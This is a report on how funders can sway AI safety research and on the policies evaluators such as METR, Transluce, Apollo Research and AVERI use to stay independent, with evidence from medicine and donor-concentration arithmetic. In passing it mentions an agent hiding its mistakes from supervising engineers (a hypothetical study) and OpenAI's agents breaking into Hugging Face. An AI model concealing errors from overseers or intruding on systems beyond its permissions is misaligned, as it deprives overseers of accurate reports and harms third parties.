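# Safeguards for the Independence of AI Safety Research

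## How funders can influence research, and where safeguards act

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers run experiments on AI models, such as testing whether a model deceives its users, and others study the laws and company policies that govern the models. Much of the money comes from organisations and people with a stake in the results: companies that sell the models, investors in those companies, philanthropists with firm views about the danger, and governments that want their own AI industries to succeed. A funder, meaning anyone who pays for research by grant, gift, contract or fee, can affect its findings without asking anyone to falsify anything. Older fields, especially medicine, have spent decades building safeguards against this, and AI safety organisations have begun to borrow them.

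### Who does the research and who pays for it

AI safety is a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online count of organisations and their staff, estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time workers, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The technical count included company teams (40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI), nonprofits that test models from outside (31 at METR, 19 at Apollo Research), university groups, mostly with fewer than twenty members, and government bodies, the largest being the UK's AI Security Institute with 50. These are rough estimates from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. Readers objected that the company figures looked too low, and the count is now a year old in a field that was growing by more than 20 per cent a year. The order of magnitude is still probably right, and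 Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

AI companies pay the safety researchers on their own teams. Nearly everyone else is funded mainly by philanthropy, especially Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by the grant-making platform Manifund, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 giving at $409 million, about 70% of the total it lists for that year, and expects $1 billion in 2026. Most of that money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The next largest funders by expected 2026 giving are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, at $250 million, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, at $200 million. Many of these figures are estimates,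 and some sums are counted twice because funders also give to one another.

AI companies also pay for outside work, often through shared funds. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business all back the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that the UK institute runs. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers in-kind (non-cash) support in the form of computing power, which it values at $250 million over five years. A single nonprofit may draw on most of these sources at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists backers of that laboratory, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences (a foundation), a university research centre, and a fund that the AI companies' industry body supports.

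Governments mostly fund their own institutes, and they have interests too. The American centre for testing AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the centre has stopped publishing its research. Former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the story feared officials would alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being close to the president might bring it more money.

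### The evidence from medicine

The best-measured reason for concern comes from drug trials. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from an international network that assesses medical evidence, drew on 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other funders. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that these papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers found no difference in how the two groups randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report,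 and the sponsored trials were better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment). However, the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often. The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low, and part of the gap may only mean that companies pay to test drugs they have good reason to expect will work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports a similar pattern: 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, against 80 per cent where industry shared the funding. The Cochrane finding on trial methods should worry anyone designing safeguards, because a checklist applied to the finished paper would have missed whatever produced the gap.

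### One study, six stages

A hypothetical case shows where else influence could enter. A nonprofit evaluator, which tests AI companies' models from outside, wants to know whether one company's coding agent hides its mistakes from the engineers who supervise it.

Funders influence research first by choosing which questions to pay for. They can do this openly, by inviting proposals on the topics they prefer. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls one version of this "industrial distraction". For example, Coca-Cola paid for research on how inactivity contributes to obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Both lines of research were genuine, but they helped their funders by drawing attention to causes other than the funders' products. Philanthropists also have preferences. *Signals in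 the Noise* (2026), a proposal for detecting loss of control over AI from public information, recommends AI safety philanthropies as the natural funders of such a monitor, but warns that their assumptions about the nature and timing of the risk could shape what it looks for.

Funders can also influence research by choosing who does it. If ten teams could do a study and their methods differ, a funder can shift the literature by backing the two whose methods tend to give welcome answers, even if it then leaves them entirely alone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of heart medicine, where drug companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that anti-arrhythmic drugs were safe and effective. Those scientists often became prominent because of the funding. A philanthropist who expects catastrophe could shift the literature in the same way by funding researchers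 who expect it too. With AI models, the company also controls which researchers get access. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from inside. In announcing the arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. Even a company that picks its evaluators purely for their skill might end up with the ones it finds easiest to work with.

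A study's design depends heavily on what data the researchers can access. The evaluator in the example needs the agent's full logs, but the company might, for good security reasons, offer only a week with the public version. Social media researchers already face similar limits. In a current collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, four laboratories receive data on teenagers' use of Meta's platform but may not ask which posts the teenagers saw. Yet Meta's internal research had found that content adjacent to eating disorders made up 10.5 per cent of the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems and 3.3 per cent of other teenagers' feeds. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the laboratories' studies cannot detect a harm that comes from content, however honest the researchers are. The choice of measure matters as much as access. When Twitter tested whether notes from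 users slowed the spread of misleading posts, it counted engagement only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing was already over.

Decisions made during analysis are smaller than earlier ones and harder for outsiders to see. For example, the evaluator must decide whether an agent that merely fails to mention a mistake has "hidden" it, and whether to discard runs in which the agent seemed to realise it was being tested. A sponsor (a funder whose contract governs a particular study) can argue each point in good faith and still bias the overall result. Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance, p < 0.1, in a study of the platform's benefits to well-being. Work with academics on possible harms to the 2020 American election applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons. It found that leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6 per cent fall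 in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so the researchers counted the result as not significant, though it would have been significant under the well-being study's threshold. Strict corrections are often good practice, but applying them to harms and not to benefits makes harms harder to establish.

The bluntest way for a funder to influence research is to control what gets published. A contract may let the sponsor block or delay a paper, and a company can withhold its own staff's findings, as Exxon did with its climate research in the late 1970s. Selective reporting, which means publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they show, is less visible. For example, Facebook employees published a paper on a measure that reduced hate speech. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper from the company on a measure that failed,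 so outsiders cannot tell how many measures it tried before one worked.

After publication, the nonprofit still needs its next grant and its next period of access. Researchers can guess what would displease a funder, and may avoid a topic or conclusion without being asked. This is anticipatory self-censorship. It leaves few traces, so an admission in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is valuable. METR wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise, including an option for companies to exit silently, and its judgement calls, such as a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. METR accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access, so the pressure came from the relationship rather than a fee. Access can also end abruptly. X (formerly Twitter) told some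 researchers to delete all the data they held or pay $42,000 a month. Philanthropic funders can withdraw support too. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation over a researcher's public statements. The dispute did not concern research findings, but it could make other grantees more cautious about what they say in public.

### Which safeguards reach which stages

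In the table, "yes" means an arrangement takes the decision away from the funder or binds it by a rule. "Partly" means the arrangement only reduces the funder's control. A dash means the decision stays with some funder or with the company that controls access to the model.

| Safeguard | Question | Researcher | Design | Analysis | Publication | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal policy (no money from named kinds of funder) | – | – | – | partly | partly | partly |
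| Many donors, none of them indispensable | partly | – | – | partly | partly | yes |
| Endowment (invested capital) or irrevocable gift | yes | – | – | partly | partly | yes |
| Pooled fund, or levy on the industry | partly | yes | – | partly | partly | partly |
| Central body assigns and pays auditors | – | yes | – | partly | partly | yes |
| Publication right (no consent needed to publish) | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
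| Firewall between money and content, or independent board | – | – | partly | yes | yes | – |
| Preregistration (public plan before results) | – | – | partly | yes | partly | – |
| Registered report (journal accepts the plan) | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Access terms for evaluators inside a company | – | – | yes | partly | yes | – |

These judgements assume that each arrangement works as intended; a badly drafted contract or a captured board would get fewer marks. All ten safeguards affect publication and nine affect analysis, but only three affect the choice of question. Only an endowment leaves that choice entirely to the researchers, and the donor has still chosen which researchers to endow. Refusing an AI company's money gets a dash under "question" because another funder then decides what to pay for.

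The entries under "design" depend on who holds the model. An evaluator funded entirely by a perpetual endowment could still have to ask the company for the logs, so the financial safeguards in the first five rows do nothing at that stage. They affect analysis and publication only indirectly, by making the researcher less afraid of losing funding at renewal. *Signals in the Noise* recommends treating company money that arrives through an intermediary foundation with the same caution as a direct payment, because it indirectly creates the same dependence. The marks for a pooled fund apply only if its contributors have no control over who receives the money.

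### Independence in fact and in appearance

An evaluator is independent in fact if neither its funders nor the company it tests changes what it asks, finds or publishes. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all its ties would have no good reason to suspect such a change. METR's policy on conflicts of interest (financial or personal stakes that could bias a person's judgement, whether or not they do) includes a test for independence in appearance. Staff list every potential conflict and ask whether publishing the full list would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust in the assessment". The test's weakness is that insiders judge how an outsider would react. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) applies the test to METR and its peers.

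An evaluator's ties to a company can draw criticism even without evidence that they affected its findings. In 2026 METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. According to METR, he joined after the investigation had ended. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports no sign that the marriage affected any finding. Critics still singled out the tie, along with links to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which much of the field's funding grew. Some White House officials now regard the existing evaluators as too close to the companies.

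Bak-Coleman points out that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up evaluators, and that staff move among all of them, then asks whether anyone would trust an environmental auditor with those ties to BP and Shell. It is hard to deny that such ties make evaluators look less independent. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that former company staff know best how to test a model, which explains the ties but does not weaken them. The ties are much weaker evidence of actual influence, however, because they don't show that anyone altered a finding. Bak-Coleman also goes too far in treating independence as ultimately a matter of perception. On that view, publicity could destroy or restore an evaluator's independence without any change in its work.

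An evaluator needs both to be independent and to look independent, because its readers cannot check its evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators therefore see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. If an evaluator only looks independent, the public gets reassurance it cannot test. A correct warning may also fail if the evaluator is independent but does not look it, because a company or government that dislikes the warning can point to the donor or the spouse instead of answering it. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that one client's fee may well leave it independent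 in that sense, but its size does not settle whether readers who learn who paid the fee will believe it is.

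## Refusing or limiting money from AI companies

The simplest argument for refusing money from AI companies is that an evaluator then has no payment to lose when it publishes bad news about them. Organisations that study AI disagree about how far to take this policy. METR turns down even personal gifts from AI company employees, while Apollo Research thinks the companies should pay their evaluators.

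### Six policies compared

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses gifts made by their employees or at an employee's direction. The ban on directed gifts matters because many wealthy people give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Without the ban, an employee could move shares into such a fund and recommend a grant to METR. In an earlier appeal for donations, METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR still takes government money. The UK's AI Security Institute is among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

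The AI Now Institute, which researches the AI industry's effects on society, refuses all corporate money. Foundations fund its work, generally with grants that aren't tied to particular projects. This rule probably hinders it less than it would hinder an organization that evaluates AI models, since policy research needs little help from AI companies.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that promotes outside auditing of AI companies. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 on the principle, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) put it, that the companies should not grade their own homework. AVERI takes no cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models, according to an interview summary, TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent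 AI auditing institute* (2026). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists several non-executive employees and former employees of frontier companies among the donors, none of whom provides a majority of the funding.

Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI systems, relies on disclosure more than refusal. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, allows it to take money from AI developers and their employees, including fees for evaluations, but requires it to publish each year the share of its revenue that comes from them. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. None came from the companies themselves, and Transluce had not carried out any paid evaluations by the time of the update. It refuses any funding that would give a funder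 editorial control or put a line of research off limits.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour among other things, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) adds that the fee may not depend on the outcome, and that Apollo accepts no other grants or investments from an organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules work best together. A fee that depended on the outcome would directly reward a favourable result, while a fee far above the market price, or a generous research grant alongside an ordinary fee, would in effect be a gift.

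Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI and builds tests of what models can do, is funded mainly by donations but also sells its work to AI companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, a small pilot for Anthropic, and several contracts with OpenAI, including one to develop the mathematics test FrontierMath. Epoch AI aims to charge at least what industry consultants would. One of the six questions it asks when choosing partners is whether it would have full editorial independence over publishable work, so that independence is a strong preference but not a requirement.

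In the table, "not stated" means that the organisation's public description of its funding or norms gives no rule on the point. The organisation may still have an internal rule.

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their employees | Free model use or credits | Staff equity and recusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses | Refuses | Uses, in large amounts | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest; applies an outsider test |
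| AI Now Institute | Refuses, as from all corporations | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AVERI | Refuses cash | Accepts from non-executives | Accepts | Not stated |
| Transluce | May accept, with disclosure | Accepts, with disclosure | May accept, with disclosure | Recuses anyone with a significant financial interest, including through a spouse or dependant |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees only, from those it evaluates | Not stated | Not stated | Recuses anyone with a financial interest |
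| Epoch AI | Accepts fees | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Staff equity and recusal

Refusing a company's money achieves little if the person running the test owns shares in the company. The usual remedy is recusal, which means taking no part in work where one has a conflict of interest. Apollo Research recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. Transluce recuses, at a minimum, people who work for the developer or who have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse, partner or dependant. It can keep someone with a lesser conflict on the project and have others check that person's work more closely.

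Rules that list specific relationships can miss other conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and then receives a lucrative job offer from her while he is evaluating the company. The example is aimed at AEF-1, a minimum standard for outside evaluations that Transluce designed its policy to meet. Transluce's policy would not automatically recuse the evaluator because of his sister's shares or the job offer, but staff would have to report both as potential conflicts, and Transluce could then decide to recuse him.

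METR's test, which asks what a reasonable outsider would think, could catch both problems without naming either in advance. But a small team may assume the outsider would be tolerant when the person with the conflict is also its best researcher. Combining automatic recusal for shares and job offers with the outsider test for everything else would leave less room for wishful thinking than either approach alone.

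Past employment is harder to handle because so many evaluators have worked for AI companies. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who co-founded the evaluator Guidelight after advising OpenAI on policy and ethics and running the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Neither Apollo's published rule nor Transluce's minimum would require a person to recuse themselves merely for having once worked at the company. Neither covers friendships either. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic under the legal standard for accountants, who generally could not audit people they had lived with or dated. That standard is easier to meet in accountancy,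 where a firm with a conflict can hand the client to another firm. In a field of roughly a thousand people, strict recusal for friendship might leave nobody qualified to do the work.

Selling shares resolves a conflict of interest more completely than recusal, but it is not always possible. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, once worked at OpenAI and later sold all her equity in the company to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. She would have sold sooner, but opportunities came only intermittently, and OpenAI did not let her donate the shares or give them to another employee. In the meantime, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of the proceeds. A rule requiring staff to sell their shares therefore also needs to cover the months or years when they cannot.

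Organisations can hold shares as well. Transluce holds no equity in AI developers or other assets directly tied to their value. Epoch AI, by contrast, invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly and its research is needed most. This makes sense as a hedge, but it also gives an organisation that measures AI progress a financial reason to hope that progress continues. The incentive is probably weak compared with donations such as the $22.7 million that Epoch AI received from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but Transluce's rule avoids it with little sacrifice.

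### Whose money counts

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic wants to give $100,000 to an evaluator. METR would refuse the gift. Transluce would accept it and count it in its published percentage. AVERI could accept it if the donor was not an executive.

A reasonable argument for accepting donations from AI company employees is that the money is their own, and one employee among thousands has little say over which evaluators the company works with. The donations become a problem when many colleagues give to the same organization. Anthropic paid Transluce nothing in 2025, yet a report that angered enough of Anthropic's staff could have cost Transluce almost a third of its revenue. Refusing donations from executives, as AVERI appears to do, or from senior decision-makers, as METR once did, excludes the people who control access to models. It does not remove the financial conflict of interest,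 because junior employees' shares also lose value after a damaging evaluation.

If the same researcher resigns in June and gives the money in July, the rules treat the gift differently, even though it comes from the same shares. METR's published bar refers to employees. Transluce counts only people whom a developer employed when they gave, so its percentage would exclude the July gift. The 38% that Transluce reported for 2025 may therefore understate how much of its revenue came from people with wealth in the two companies. Other organisations disclose that former employees are donors. AVERI lists them as a group, and Epoch AI lists $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund focused on AI. Asking donors what they own, as well as where they work, would close this gap. It would also cover the foundations of people who invested in AI companies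 without ever working there, whose donations none of the six public policies treats as company money. METR, for example, receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Foundations that a company controls are easier to deal with, and Transluce has the clearest rule. It treats an organisation affiliated with an AI developer as a developer too if largely the same people govern both, and it names the OpenAI Foundation as an example. That foundation is one of the field's largest funders, so a policy that covered only companies could still let in a great deal of money. Funders outside the AI companies can also have interests that matter. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer, and AVERI wants insurers to take audits into account when they set prices. A rule about AI developers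 does not cover that connection.

Some organisations that refuse cash from AI companies still accept computing credits, while others refuse both. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have all offered credits to AVERI, and METR uses free model access for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Credits are less risky than cash in that they can't be spent on salaries. But if METR would otherwise have bought the same model use, each dollar of credits frees a dollar for salaries, and losing the credits would leave a gap in its budget. Transluce discloses credits in the research that uses them. Another option is a grant specifically for computing, such as the $600,000 that Epoch AI received from Coefficient Giving in July 2026. Such a grant can pay for the use of publicly sold models, but an evaluator still needs the company's permission to test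 an unreleased one.

None of the six public policies mentions matched donations, where an employer adds to an employee's gift. If Anthropic matched the researcher's $100,000, the evaluator would receive another $100,000 of company money, directed by an employee. METR's rule would exclude both the gift and the match. AVERI could keep the gift but would have to refuse the match as company cash. Apollo Research would have to refuse a match from any company it evaluated, because the match would be a grant outside the contract. Transluce could accept both and report the match as developer revenue, provided that the payment service showed where the money came from. Matching funds often arrive through such services in batches, so an evaluator needs to ask about their source to apply its policy.

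### The argument over paid evaluation

One reason to refuse AI companies' money is that a small organisation can come to depend on it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that many assessors are small enough for this to happen, which puts their objectivity and credibility at risk. Apollo's ban on fees that depend on results does not remove this risk, because the evaluator will usually want to be hired again. If a company pays $1 million a year and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90 to 60 per cent, publishing the report costs the evaluator an expected $300,000, even though it keeps this year's fee. An organisation with twenty such clients could absorb that loss, but one with two might have to lay people off.

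Refusal also affects what an organisation can study. METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research directions it finds most promising, and its *Why donate?* says it keeps its evaluations trustworthy by having a wide range of independent donors. The benefit to credibility is limited. Gyges judged METR not meaningfully independent even though it takes no company money. Companies also have other ways to put pressure on critics, and an evaluator that refuses every fee is still exposed to them. Barnes, writing about researchers and company employees, including herself, said that many had felt unable to share criticism of the companies beyond a few trusted people. She gave the companies' informal power as one of the main reasons, which at its mildest meant that they would be a little less keen to collaborate.

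The main practical objection is that refusal leaves less money to compete for staff, a point Barnes made in METR's earlier fundraising appeal. AI companies' arguments for their models' safety are growing more complex and depend more on details of how the models were trained. METR has to compete with the companies for people who can check these arguments. Barnes wrote that fundraising had held back METR's recruitment to some degree, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering".

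METR has since shown that an evaluator can refuse company money and still raise a lot. According to METR's *Updates*, it secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies. This weakens the objection for METR, though base salary excludes the equity that makes up much of a researcher's pay at an AI company. It weakens the objection less for other organizations, because METR is probably the best-known evaluator and donors who want to fund one will often think of it first. Transluce would have lost 38% of its 2025 revenue under METR's rule, unless other donors had replaced the money.

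Apollo Research goes further and argues that payment is desirable in itself. It wants evaluation to become an industry like the established ones, with evaluators fairly paid, and considers client fees sensible until better mechanisms exist. Epoch AI gives a related reason for charging full price, which is to avoid accidentally subsidising its partners. This is a strong point, because when a charity tests a model for free, its donors cover a cost that a very rich company could easily pay, and that money can't fund research that no company would buy.

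The law is also moving towards making AI companies pay for their own audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries. If the evaluators most worried about AI risk all refused this work, it would go to firms less concerned about taking the companies' money and perhaps less familiar with the models.

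Financial auditors in the United States take fees from the companies they audit, but since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, including Enron's, a separate body has inspected the auditors of public companies and can punish them. Brundage wants an equivalent for AI that could impose fines and withdraw accreditation, and worries that without quality control auditors might produce many poor audits for profit. Until such a body exists, AI evaluators who take fees have the same incentives as financial auditors but lack that supervision. Payment seems easiest to defend for compliance checks, where a written standard limits how far an auditor can favour the company and a second auditor could repeat the work. Refusing payment is more valuable when an evaluator has to judge something open-ended, such as whether a model's misbehaviour in testing is a sign of danger, because a reader has little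 besides the evaluator's reputation to rely on.

### Refusing tobacco money

Medicine has a longer history of refusing industry money, mostly from tobacco companies. Some journals also refuse to publish research funded by the tobacco industry. In 2010 *PLOS Medicine* stopped considering papers if a tobacco company had supported the study or the researchers, and in 2013 *The BMJ* and three of its sister journals stopped publishing research that the industry had funded in whole or in part. University policies vary more. Some public health schools refuse tobacco grants, while the regents of the University of California debated a ban in 2007 but decided to require extra review of proposals instead.

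The tobacco industry still found researchers to fund. In 2017 Philip Morris International pledged close to $1 billion over twelve years to a new grant-making body, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said their schools would not take its grants, but other researchers accepted them. Transluce's rule on company-controlled foundations addresses a similar route, but it depends on who governs the foundation, so a foundation with its own board could fall outside the rule even if one company supplied all its money.

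In 1998 the health researchers Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. This supports an editor's suspicion of industry-funded work, but the study compared authors with and without ties, so it does not measure the effect of a refusal policy. That effect would be difficult to measure because a paper that *The BMJ* turns away can appear in another journal, and a university that gives up tobacco grants may then study different questions, which makes its findings before and after hard to compare.

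## Spreading funding over many donors

An evaluator that accepts no money from AI companies can still depend on one foundation for most of its budget. Spreading income over many donors reduces how much funding any one of them can withdraw. How well this works depends on the size of the largest gifts and on whether the donors' wealth tends to rise and fall at the same time.

### Measuring donor concentration

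Donor concentration is how far an organisation's income depends on one or a few funders. The simplest measure is the largest donor's share, which is the share of income the organisation would lose if that donor left. This measure doesn't reflect how the remaining income is divided. An organisation with three donors giving 40%, 30% and 30% is in a weaker position than one that gets 40% from a foundation and the rest from hundreds of people, but the largest donor's share is 40% in both cases.

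The effective number of donors takes every share into account. To find it, square each donor's share of income, add the squares, and divide 1 by the total:

effective number of donors = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The effective number of donors is one divided by the sum of the squares of each donor's share of the funding. If ten donors give equal amounts, the effective number is ten. If their gifts are unequal, it is lower, because squaring gives the large shares more weight. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

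Suppose a nonprofit has five donors, who give 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10% of its income. The squares of these fractions (0.16, 0.04, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01) add up to 0.26, so it has 1/0.26, or about 3.8, effective donors. Now suppose the largest donor, one of the 20% donors and one of the 10% donors all hold their wealth in shares in the same AI company. A crash in the share price would hit all three at once, and so would a report that damaged the company. For this purpose they are one donor giving 70%. The squares are now 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and the effective number falls to about 1.9.

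The difference matters most when money runs short. If the nonprofit spends $100,000 a month and has a six-month reserve of $600,000, losing the 40% donor opens a gap of $40,000 a month, which the reserve can cover for 15 months. Losing all three linked donors opens a gap of $70,000 a month, which it can cover for less than nine. That may be too little time to find new funders, especially if other nonprofits have lost the same donors and are looking too. These figures hold only if the nonprofit cuts no spending and may use the whole reserve, which it could not do if the money were permanent capital.

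It also makes sense to count donors with unrelated fortunes as one if they all follow the same adviser, because a nonprofit that loses the adviser's confidence can lose several grants at once. A careful organisation would calculate its effective number of donors twice, grouping them first by the source of their wealth and then by who makes their decisions.

### How concentrated the field is

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of the 2025 total on Manifund's list of funders. An organisation supported by all the funders on the list, in the same proportions, would have about 1.8 effective donors. Based on the funders' expected giving for 2026, it would have about 2.7, with most of the increase coming from Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation. Both figures are rough because the list itself is rough, and it leaves out governments.

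Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than herself and Dustin Moskovitz, across all its causes. The same staff advise all of these donors, so having more of them does not spread out the decisions about funding.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its own money and that of Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, make up a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and argues that new funders could correct its blind spots. For example, it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been paying for some. It also argues that a conservative policy group gains more from a recognisably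 conservative funder than from the same sum from Silicon Valley, and that Good Ventures may not want to fund such a group anyway.

Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want to get less than half their income from any single source. This creates an implicit match, because a nonprofit that will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures can accept another dollar from it for each dollar raised elsewhere. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches for the same purpose. Matching gives new donors a good reason to join, but a nonprofit that gets half its income from one funder has fewer than four effective donors, however many others it recruits.

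A percentage also doesn't show whether anyone could replace the main funder. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, proposes that the real test of over-concentration is whether another funder could become the majority funder if the largest one left. Lewars thinks many of Coefficient Giving's grantees would fail this test. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This is one person's recollection, and Lewars runs a firm that advises donors and admits to a conflict of interest, but it is a rare first-hand description of organisations censoring themselves because of how a funder might react. Lewars adds that smaller organisations usually follow the dominant funders' assessments. If so, a nonprofit that lost Coefficient Giving's support might soon lose other donors who took the decision as a bad sign.

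Some organisations have many funders. METR names more than a dozen, including the Audacious Project (an initiative housed at TED that brought METR its first large-scale funding), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. FAR.AI has five principal supporters, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* credits this variety with helping it stay independent and survive changes in the funding climate. Neither list gives amounts, so FAR.AI's support could be split almost evenly among the five or come almost entirely from one. The five may also overlap, since one of them, Coefficient Giving, has funded another, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Publishing each large donor's share as well as its name would let readers judge how concentrated the funding is.

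### Donors who depend on the same share prices

The field suddenly lost a major funder in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and the FTX Foundation, which had funded AI safety and other causes popular with effective altruists, collapsed with it. Lewars recalls the damage as severe even though the foundation supplied a fairly small part of the effective altruism movement's money. According to Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026), the movement was still dealing with the collapse when the prospect of new AI fortunes arose.

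The new money could be far larger. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned share listings. Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that roughly $300 billion could reach philanthropy over several years. Much of this money would go to other causes, such as animal welfare and global health. But if only 2% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $800 million a year, more than all the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025.

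Hundreds of newly rich employees would make the field's donor lists much longer, but their wealth would mostly be in two companies whose share prices are likely to move together, since bad news about demand for AI would hurt both. Stan concludes that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". For example, Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, notes that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research after the Hugging Face break-in, and that Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and still funds it. If Coefficient Giving came to rely on donors with OpenAI shares, Redwood would be investigating the company its donors' wealth depended on.

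Donations that rise and fall with the AI industry would be largest when AI was advancing fastest, which is when safety research would need them most. That makes sense for budgeting, but it does nothing for independence, because the donors still have a conflict of interest.

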